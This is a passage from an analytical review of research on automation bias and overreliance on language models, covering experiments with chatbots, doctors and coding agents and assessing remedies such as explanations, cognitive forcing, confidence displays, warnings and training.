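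The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per question. Those with the time limit got fewer questions right, but when they consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about as often as those without it (72% compared with 75%). Similarly, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues found in 2017 that interrupting medical students did not change how much automation bias they showed. Neither result rules out Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation by attention. A person with 30 seconds can still focus on a single question, while a pilot has to divide their attention between several tasks.

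Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning instead of just making a particular error. Their data cannot establish that people stopped reasoning, because someone who read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing typed the same answer as someone who copied it without thinking. Skitka's data on button presses have the same limitation.

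### Doctors with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources.

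Half of the doctors received the model's six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers added errors to three of them. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

Assessors scored each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors given unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference for the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was 18.3 points.

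Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the doctors did equally well on the other three, the differences on the flawed cases would be about twice as large, roughly 28 and 37 points.

The trial had no group without the model, so its results combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, as in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study. The puzzle experiment separates the two: right answers raised scores by 25.2 points and wrong answers lowered them by 14.3, a total difference of 39.5. If the same split applied to the doctors, about a third of the difference in the trial would be harm.

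The trial is good evidence that trained professionals do worse when a model's advice is wrong than when it is right. It cannot show whether the doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. It also cannot show whether their training helped, because every doctor received it.

### Fluent answers and uneven reliability

An operator can learn an alarm's error rate, but a language model's error rate varies with the kind of question, so users need to judge how far to trust each answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this from the model's explanation alone.

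In the study, 301 people read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers chose questions on which the models had varying levels of confidence, so the models' accuracy ranged from only 50% to 63%, lower than it would have been on the full question sets.

With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right one a higher probability of being correct about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence figures, which participants never saw, would have done so 75% to 78% of the time. In Lee and See's terms, people's trust had poor resolution, and access to those figures could have improved it.

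The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. People had more confidence in answers with long explanations but were no better at telling which answers were right. This supports the older finding that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures, which also raised trust without giving them a better basis for it.

Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and those who judged the short-answer questions were told not to look anything up. A doctor reading about her own field would probably do better. But people often ask a language model about subjects they do not know well, so the results are relevant to much ordinary use.

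### Answers that are partly right or hard to check

A mark on a mammogram is either in the right place or not, but a page of text can contain nine sound claims and one false one. A user has to check each claim separately to keep the sound ones without accepting the false one. The sound claims may also make her less suspicious of the false one, but none of these experiments tested that.

Checking a language model's output can take as long as doing the work without the model. Someone who asks for a summary of a long report, for example, has to read the report to be sure that the summary omits nothing important. Lyell and Coiera's idea of verification complexity would therefore predict more automation bias with language models than with aids whose output is quick to check.

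The evidence for that prediction is thin. Shaw and Nave's puzzles needed only short calculations, but people still followed four out of five of the wrong answers they received. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20, which is easy to see once one thinks of adding the prices. People can follow wrong advice even when checking is easy, perhaps because they see no reason to check. Whether they follow more of it when checking is harder remains untested here. To find out, researchers would have to give people equally wrong answers that take different amounts of effort to verify.

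### Knowledge workers and coding agents

Experiments last an hour or so, but people use language models at work for months. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. This resembles Lee and Moray's 1994 finding about trust and self-confidence.

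The survey recorded what people remembered about their own thinking, which may differ from what they did, as it did for the pilots Mosier and colleagues studied. The survey also found only a correlation, and people might be confident in the AI because they use it for easy tasks that need little thought.

Usage records don't rely on people's memory. Some of the most useful come from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. The user has to watch for mistakes and step in, which is much closer to a pilot's job than reading an answer in a chat window. Anthropic reports that people who use its agent, Claude Code, also spend a lot of time with it, an average of 20 hours a week.

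By default, Claude Code asks for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of individual requests, according to *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), a blog post that cites Anthropic's data.

That figure is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it. If only three requests in 100 were harmful, someone who read every request would also approve 97%. To tell careful users from careless ones, a developer would need to know how many of the harmful requests they refused.

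Anthropic also compared new and experienced users. Blockchain News reports that new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Parasuraman and Manzey's model would predict the growth in automatic approval after many uneventful sessions, but the rise in interruptions seems inconsistent with the model. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of Anthropic's findings, describes experienced users as letting the agent run and intervening only when needed, which may be a sensible way to divide attention. But the additional interruptions may just replace refusals, because a user who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while a user who has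 switched on automatic approval has to interrupt.

The change has other possible explanations. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted in The Greek Courier, acknowledges that manual approval is the default setting, so some people may just have changed the settings to suit themselves. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session. Above all, these figures do not include the mistakes that users missed. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies again, because we cannot call users complacent for checking less without knowing how often they ought to check.

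### The case for measuring overreliance directly

In the current version of their 2025 paper, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures of overreliance do not suit language models. Most experiments give a person one piece of advice and record whether they accept it. A conversation may have no single moment of acceptance, because an early suggestion can shape how the person thinks about the problem and what they ask next.

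They give the example of a model that argues for one of two options. If the user agrees with the argument but chooses the other option, it is unclear whether she relied on the model. For open-ended tasks, they suggest measuring how much of the model's output remains in the user's final work. For conversations, they suggest tracking the model's influence turn by turn. They also recommend recording whether people open the sources, planting errors to see who catches them, and following up days or weeks later when advice takes time to have an effect.

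Planted errors are the most useful of these for detecting overreliance, because researchers know in advance which output is wrong. The amount of text that users keep measures reliance but not overreliance, since a person who copies a perfect letter word for word has relied on the model completely and made no mistake.

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that a person has overrelied if she used the model and did not achieve her goal. This measure helps when there is no correct answer to compare with, but it can mislead. Someone who follows a model's good career advice and still doesn't get the job has not necessarily relied on the model too much.

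To see how often overreliance appears in reports of harm, researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. They had three language models classify 1,339 incidents from their titles and descriptions, and all three labeled the same 147 (11%) as overreliance.

One of the researchers then classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. The models had flagged 37 of the 100 as overreliance. The researcher agreed on 26 of those and found 11 more among the other 63. If those rates held for the whole database, about 103 of the 147 flagged incidents would be overreliance and the models would have missed about 208 others, for a total of around 311, more than twice the published count. This estimate is doubtful because the paper describes half the sample as flagged, while its table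 shows 37 of 100.

Even a precise count wouldn't show how common overreliance is. The database covers all kinds of AI, not just language models, and contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Nobody knows how many uses of AI the count should be compared with.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of harm is limited so far and that the known cases are often isolated. They attribute this partly to a lack of good measures. That lack is a good reason to start measuring, but it is not evidence that the problem is widespread, because evidence would be just as scarce if the problem were rare.

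### When following the model is the better choice

People can also do worse by relying too little on a good model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 doctors, half of whom could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual sources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

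The doctors with GPT-4 therefore had access to a model that was better at diagnosis than they were, but gained almost nothing from it. They may have rejected its correct answers, which would be underreliance. But the researchers wrote the prompts when the model was tested alone, so the doctors may also have received worse answers because their own prompts were less effective.

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants saw the model's answers to multiple-choice questions before giving their own. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. The table is calculated from the averages the researchers report.

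| For every 100 questions | Kept the model's answer | Changed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right (about 50)** | 43 | 7 |
| **Model wrong (about 50)** | 39 | 11, of which 6 became right |

The overreliance rate, measured by outcome, was about 78%, and the underreliance rate was about 14%. When people changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, but the model had been right on 39% of the same questions, so they would have done slightly better by keeping every answer. In earlier research, people without specialist knowledge had scored 35% on similar questions by themselves, so deferring to a model that was right about half the time was reasonable. Under Fok and Weld's approach, which grades the strategy rather than the outcome, most of the 39 wrong answers that people accepted would not count as overreliance.

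The sabotaged chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment was right about half the time, but it still helped people on balance. The average of their scores when it was right and when it was wrong is 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. If people behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, it would raise their scores as long as it was right on more than about 36% of questions.

The benefit shrinks as the user improves. In the third experiment, some people were paid for correct answers and told after each question whether they had been right. They scored 64% on a question without the chatbot and 63% on questions with it. The chatbot's wrong answers could lower their scores more because they would have got more of those questions right themselves.

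### What has been replicated?

The evidence is strongest for commission errors. In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies in this section tested the finding.

| Older finding | Evidence with language models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People act on wrong advice | Shaw and Nave; Qazi and colleagues | Replicated |
| Expertise and training do not fully protect people | Qazi and colleagues | Supported by one small trial with no unaided group |
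| People who trust an aid more rely on it more | Shaw and Nave; the survey of knowledge workers | Supported by correlations |
| Presentation can raise trust without improving judgement | Steyvers and colleagues | Replicated for the length of explanations |
| People check less after long uneventful use | Records of coding agents | Suggested, but without data on missed errors |
| People miss problems that an aid does not flag | None | Untested |
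| Competing tasks make people monitor an aid less | A time limit on a single task | Untested |
| Constant reliability makes people worse at catching failures | None | Untested |
| A second person does not reduce errors | None | Untested |

The untested findings may well hold. A chat window doesn't obviously make it easier to notice what a list leaves out, and people who use coding agents often do other work while the agent runs. But assuming so is risky, because researchers had also assumed that automation bias occurred only when people did several tasks at once, until Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review challenged that.

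The experiments may also give a poor idea of how people treat more accurate models. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half the questions, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half the cases. Users of a more accurate model might catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did.

Coding agents are a good way to test the findings from aviation. Researchers could give programmers an agent that makes a few planted mistakes, have half of them answer messages while it works, and count how many mistakes each group catches. They could also vary whether the agent's error rate stays constant, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did with their monitoring routine in 1993. A third group could do the same programming without an agent, to show how many mistakes people make and miss on their own.

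## Which remedies reduce overreliance?

A remedy for overreliance helps only if it makes people warier of a model's wrong answers without making them too wary of its right ones. The user in the opening section's example accepted 15 of 20 wrong answers and 78 of 80 right ones, and corrected 60% of the wrong answers she rejected. Suppose a warning leads her to reject four more wrong answers, of which she corrects 2.4 on average. She gains nothing if she also rejects 2.4 more right answers, which is only 3% of the 80.

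A more accurate model leaves less room for this mistake. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same 20-point fall in her overreliance rate would mean correcting only 0.6 more answers in 100. She would lose that benefit by rejecting another 0.6% of the right ones. In general, a remedy raises accuracy only if

*p*Δ*u* < (1 − *p*)*c*Δ*o*,

where *p* is the share of the model's answers that are right, *c* is the share of rejected wrong answers that the user corrects, Δ*o* is the fall in the overreliance rate and Δ*u* is the rise in the underreliance rate. A larger rise in underreliance may be worth accepting where a wrong answer does unusual harm, as with drug doses.

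### Explanations

An AI's explanations could reduce overreliance by helping people spot bad reasons and reject the advice. In early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI explained itself, but this doesn't show that they got better at rejecting bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI was more accurate than the people in nearly all of these experiments, so explanations that only persuaded people to agree more often would also have raised their scores. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%.

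Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

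On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its top answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. They therefore reduced underreliance but increased overreliance.

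The book reviews were an exception, since explaining the AI's top answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these errors themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, but they saved time and often made decisions more accurate. A hospital might want them for those reasons, but should not rely on them to protect patients from the AI's mistakes.

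### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting the route reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. It made no difference on the easy mazes or on the medium ones, where the researchers had predicted it would.

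For example, suppose a correct answer earns ten cents and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. A person who checks every answer and corrects every wrong one earns, on average, two cents more per question than a person who accepts everything. She will check if she would be willing to do the work for less than two cents per question.

| Task | Effort of checking without an explanation | Effort with an explanation | What she does |
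|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 1 cent | 0.5 cents | Checks either way |
| Hard maze | 5 cents | 1 cent | Checks only with the explanation |
| Review that she has to read in full either way | 3 cents | 3 cents | Accepts either way |

The account also predicts that higher pay reduces overreliance, and in a later study it did. In other studies, explanations that took less effort to follow reduced overreliance more. A highlighted route, for instance, is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right".

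This explains why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations, but not why explanations sometimes did harm. If checking takes the same effort with or without an explanation, people should accept as many wrong answers as before, not more. Bansal and colleagues observed that a reader who sees a highlighted positive sentence at the start of a review can easily stop there and miss the negative ending. This may explain the harm, since the highlight makes it easier to find support for the AI's answer but not evidence against it.

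In the maze study, explanations also raised overall accuracy on the hardest mazes, so people did not cancel the benefit by rejecting more right answers. But anyone who followed a wrong route could see it cross a wall, while a language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no such obvious fault.

The benefit of checking also shrinks as a model improves. If the AI in the example were wrong only 2% of the time, checking would gain the person 0.2 cents per question, and she would accept every answer even with the explanation. The account of Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore implies that explanations will protect people least from the rare errors of a very accurate model, unless those errors cause large losses.

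### Explanations from language models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations that people could not easily check. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

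| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided arguments made people accept more answers whether or not they were right. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, though the researchers conclude that traces had the same effect as one-sided arguments. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call "false trust", was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, though they write that explanations increased it.

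Arguments on both sides gave the most promising result. Palod and colleagues say only this format helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although the summaries also did both by smaller margins. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point fall in wrong answers accepted could be due to chance. People accepted the most wrong answers when they saw one-sided arguments, yet they rated these arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

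Palod and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues on general-knowledge questions. A language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. This fits the cost-benefit account, since a source gives people a way to check the answer and an inconsistency is a fault they can see.

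### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs with about 200 people choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. One design gave the AI's advice only on request, another made people wait for it, and the third asked them to decide before seeing it and then let them revise their answer.

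People followed significantly less wrong advice with cognitive forcing designs than with simpler designs that displayed an explanation or the AI's uncertainty. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs less. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort, benefited most. Cognitive forcing may therefore help least with people who are least inclined to check the AI's advice.

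The effect of forcing designs when the AI was right is less clear. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that people did about equally well with the forcing designs and the simpler ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that the forcing designs also reduced reliance on correct advice. Both could be accurate if the fall was too small to be statistically significant. In the example at the start of this section, a three-point fall in acceptance of right answers cancelled the benefit of a 20-point fall in acceptance of wrong ones, and an experiment with 200 people could easily miss a three-point change.

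Asking people to decide before seeing the AI's advice has a further drawback. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 study by Cabitza and colleagues in which doctors read heart recordings and scans. Seeing the AI's advice first made the doctors more accurate overall, but also more easily misled when that advice was wrong. Those who decided first sometimes clung to their own judgement, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them.

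Users' dislike of these obstacles is also a practical problem. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that professionals may tolerate them when the stakes are high, but that consumers typically abandon products that demand mental effort. Buçinca's group has built a system that asks questions to estimate how much a person will rely on the AI, and intervenes more with people who seem likely to rely on it heavily. Designers could also reserve the obstacles for consequential actions, such as approving a payment.

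### Showing how sure the model is

If a model showed low confidence mainly when it was wrong, people could reject more of its wrong answers and keep the right ones. The AI in Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task came fairly close to this. It got eight of 50 reviews wrong, and seven of those errors were among its 25 least confident answers.

The other 18 answers in that group were right, so a person who rejected all 25 would reject far more right answers than wrong ones. She would do better to judge those 25 reviews herself. If she got 82% of them right, the average for people without the AI, and accepted the AI's other 25 answers, of which 24 were right, she would score 89% overall. People who saw the AI's confidence also scored 89%, but they may not have used this strategy. The 82% assumption may also be too high, since reviews that are hard for an AI may be hard for people too.

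Bansal and colleagues also tried giving arguments on both sides when the AI was less confident. People agreed with those answers less often, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. They may have doubted an answer without being able to work out a better one. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result from Zhang and colleagues (2020), in which confidence scores improved people's trust but not their decisions. People could not tell which answers were wrong among those with the same score.

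These results help us judge hedging language, one of the two safeguards that OpenAI lists in the GPT-4 system card. Hedges help people choose which answers to check only if the model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones. If it hedged every answer, the hedges would only be a general warning. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's poorly calibrated confidence before displaying it, and OpenAI found that GPT-4's later training had made its confidence less reliable.

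OpenAI did not report how often GPT-4's hedged and unhedged answers were wrong. Hedging is a plausible safeguard, but without those figures we can't tell how well it works. The figures alone would not settle this, because people may read a phrase such as "I may be mistaken" differently from a confidence score.

### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that a simple warning can reduce overreliance. In the study, 175 students classified pictures of invented tissue samples by which colour of cell was more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours. The students could see the right answer in the picture, so the advice was easy to check.

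| Message about the AI | Errors when the advice was wrong | Errors on equally difficult samples when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% of the recommendations … are correct" | 20% | 6% |
| No figure | 29% | 5% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising an AI's errors is better than emphasising its accuracy, but the difference between the groups given these two messages was not significant. The clearest effect appeared in the second half of the wrong advice. Students given no figure for the AI's accuracy followed more of the wrong advice than they had in the first half, while those who knew that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong stayed cautious.

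A second experiment, with 198 people, tested a general notice that AI can be biased and make mistakes. With the notice, errors after wrong advice fell from about 30% to 17%, while errors on equally difficult samples with right advice stayed at about 6%. This is some of the best evidence for a remedy that reduces reliance only on wrong advice. People who had seen the notice also made fewer errors on the same kind of sample after the AI was removed, about 14% compared with 28%. In a third experiment, however, people with the notice and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

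Skitka's "Verify" prompts had no effect, perhaps because her students already knew that the aid could make mistakes. Many chatbot users have also seen a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, so another notice may have little effect, especially if checking an answer takes much longer than looking at a picture.

The same doubts apply to documentation, the other safeguard in the GPT-4 card. Vicente and Matute's participants saw the warning just before the task, while documentation works only if people read it and remember it when they need it. Documentation would be more useful if it identified the subjects on which the model makes the most mistakes, because users could then focus their checks there.

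### Training and accountability

Training may work better if it covers the subject of the task as well as the AI. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Dikmen and Burns in which 40 students evaluated loans, and those who received information about lending relied less on wrong advice. Among 210 nurses and doctors in another study, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with an AI's false advice about wounds. The second result is a correlation, but both are plausible because people who know the subject can recognise more errors.

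A little knowledge of AI may even increase overreliance. In a 2024 study of 9,000 people by Horowitz and Kahn, those who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to appropriate reliance. Because the study compared people with different levels of knowledge, it cannot show what a short course would do. Still, it suggests that a company should test employees' decisions after such a course, as well as their recall of the material.

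In a study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw an AI system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than people who saw its strengths first, but they also relied on it less and underestimated what it could do. Showing trainees only failures may therefore replace overreliance with underreliance.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. In a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose job candidates. They checked more after learning that the AI could make mistakes, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. In Skitka's research, students made fewer errors when they had to justify their accuracy, although pilots did not. Romeo and Conti therefore go too far when they cite the Kupfer experiment to argue that accountability lacks empirical backing.

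### Is checking more important than trust?

Romeo and Conti confirm that trust strongly affects reliance but doubt that excess trust alone causes automation bias. In one study they review, trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much dermatologists relied on an AI. Mental effort, time pressure and the order in which people see information also affected reliance. Correcting people's trust may therefore leave much of their overreliance in place.

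Vicente and Matute's results also support this view. The students who were given no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than the other groups' estimates, but they followed more of its wrong advice than any other group.

Romeo and Conti conclude that getting people to check AI advice is more promising than giving them explanations. Buçinca's results, which favour more mental effort, are compatible with those of Vasconcelos and colleagues, which favour less, although Romeo and Conti see a tension between them. Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, and a good explanation reduces the work of checking it. A product could do both, for example by asking a lawyer to confirm each citation and showing the relevant page of the judgment beside it.

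The evidence that more checking helps is still limited. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who checked more thoroughly made better choices, but this may be because careful people both check more and choose better. People checked less when the dashboard gave each candidate a single score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality, yet their choices were not significantly worse.

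Checking also helps less if people look only for agreement. Romeo and Conti discuss three studies, one of them involving 124 police officers, that found no general automation bias, because people mostly accepted advice that matched what they already believed. An officer who rereads the evidence to confirm his first impression has made an effort, but he may be no more likely to find a mistake.

Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues that tested several interventions on people's reliance on language models. The interventions reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.
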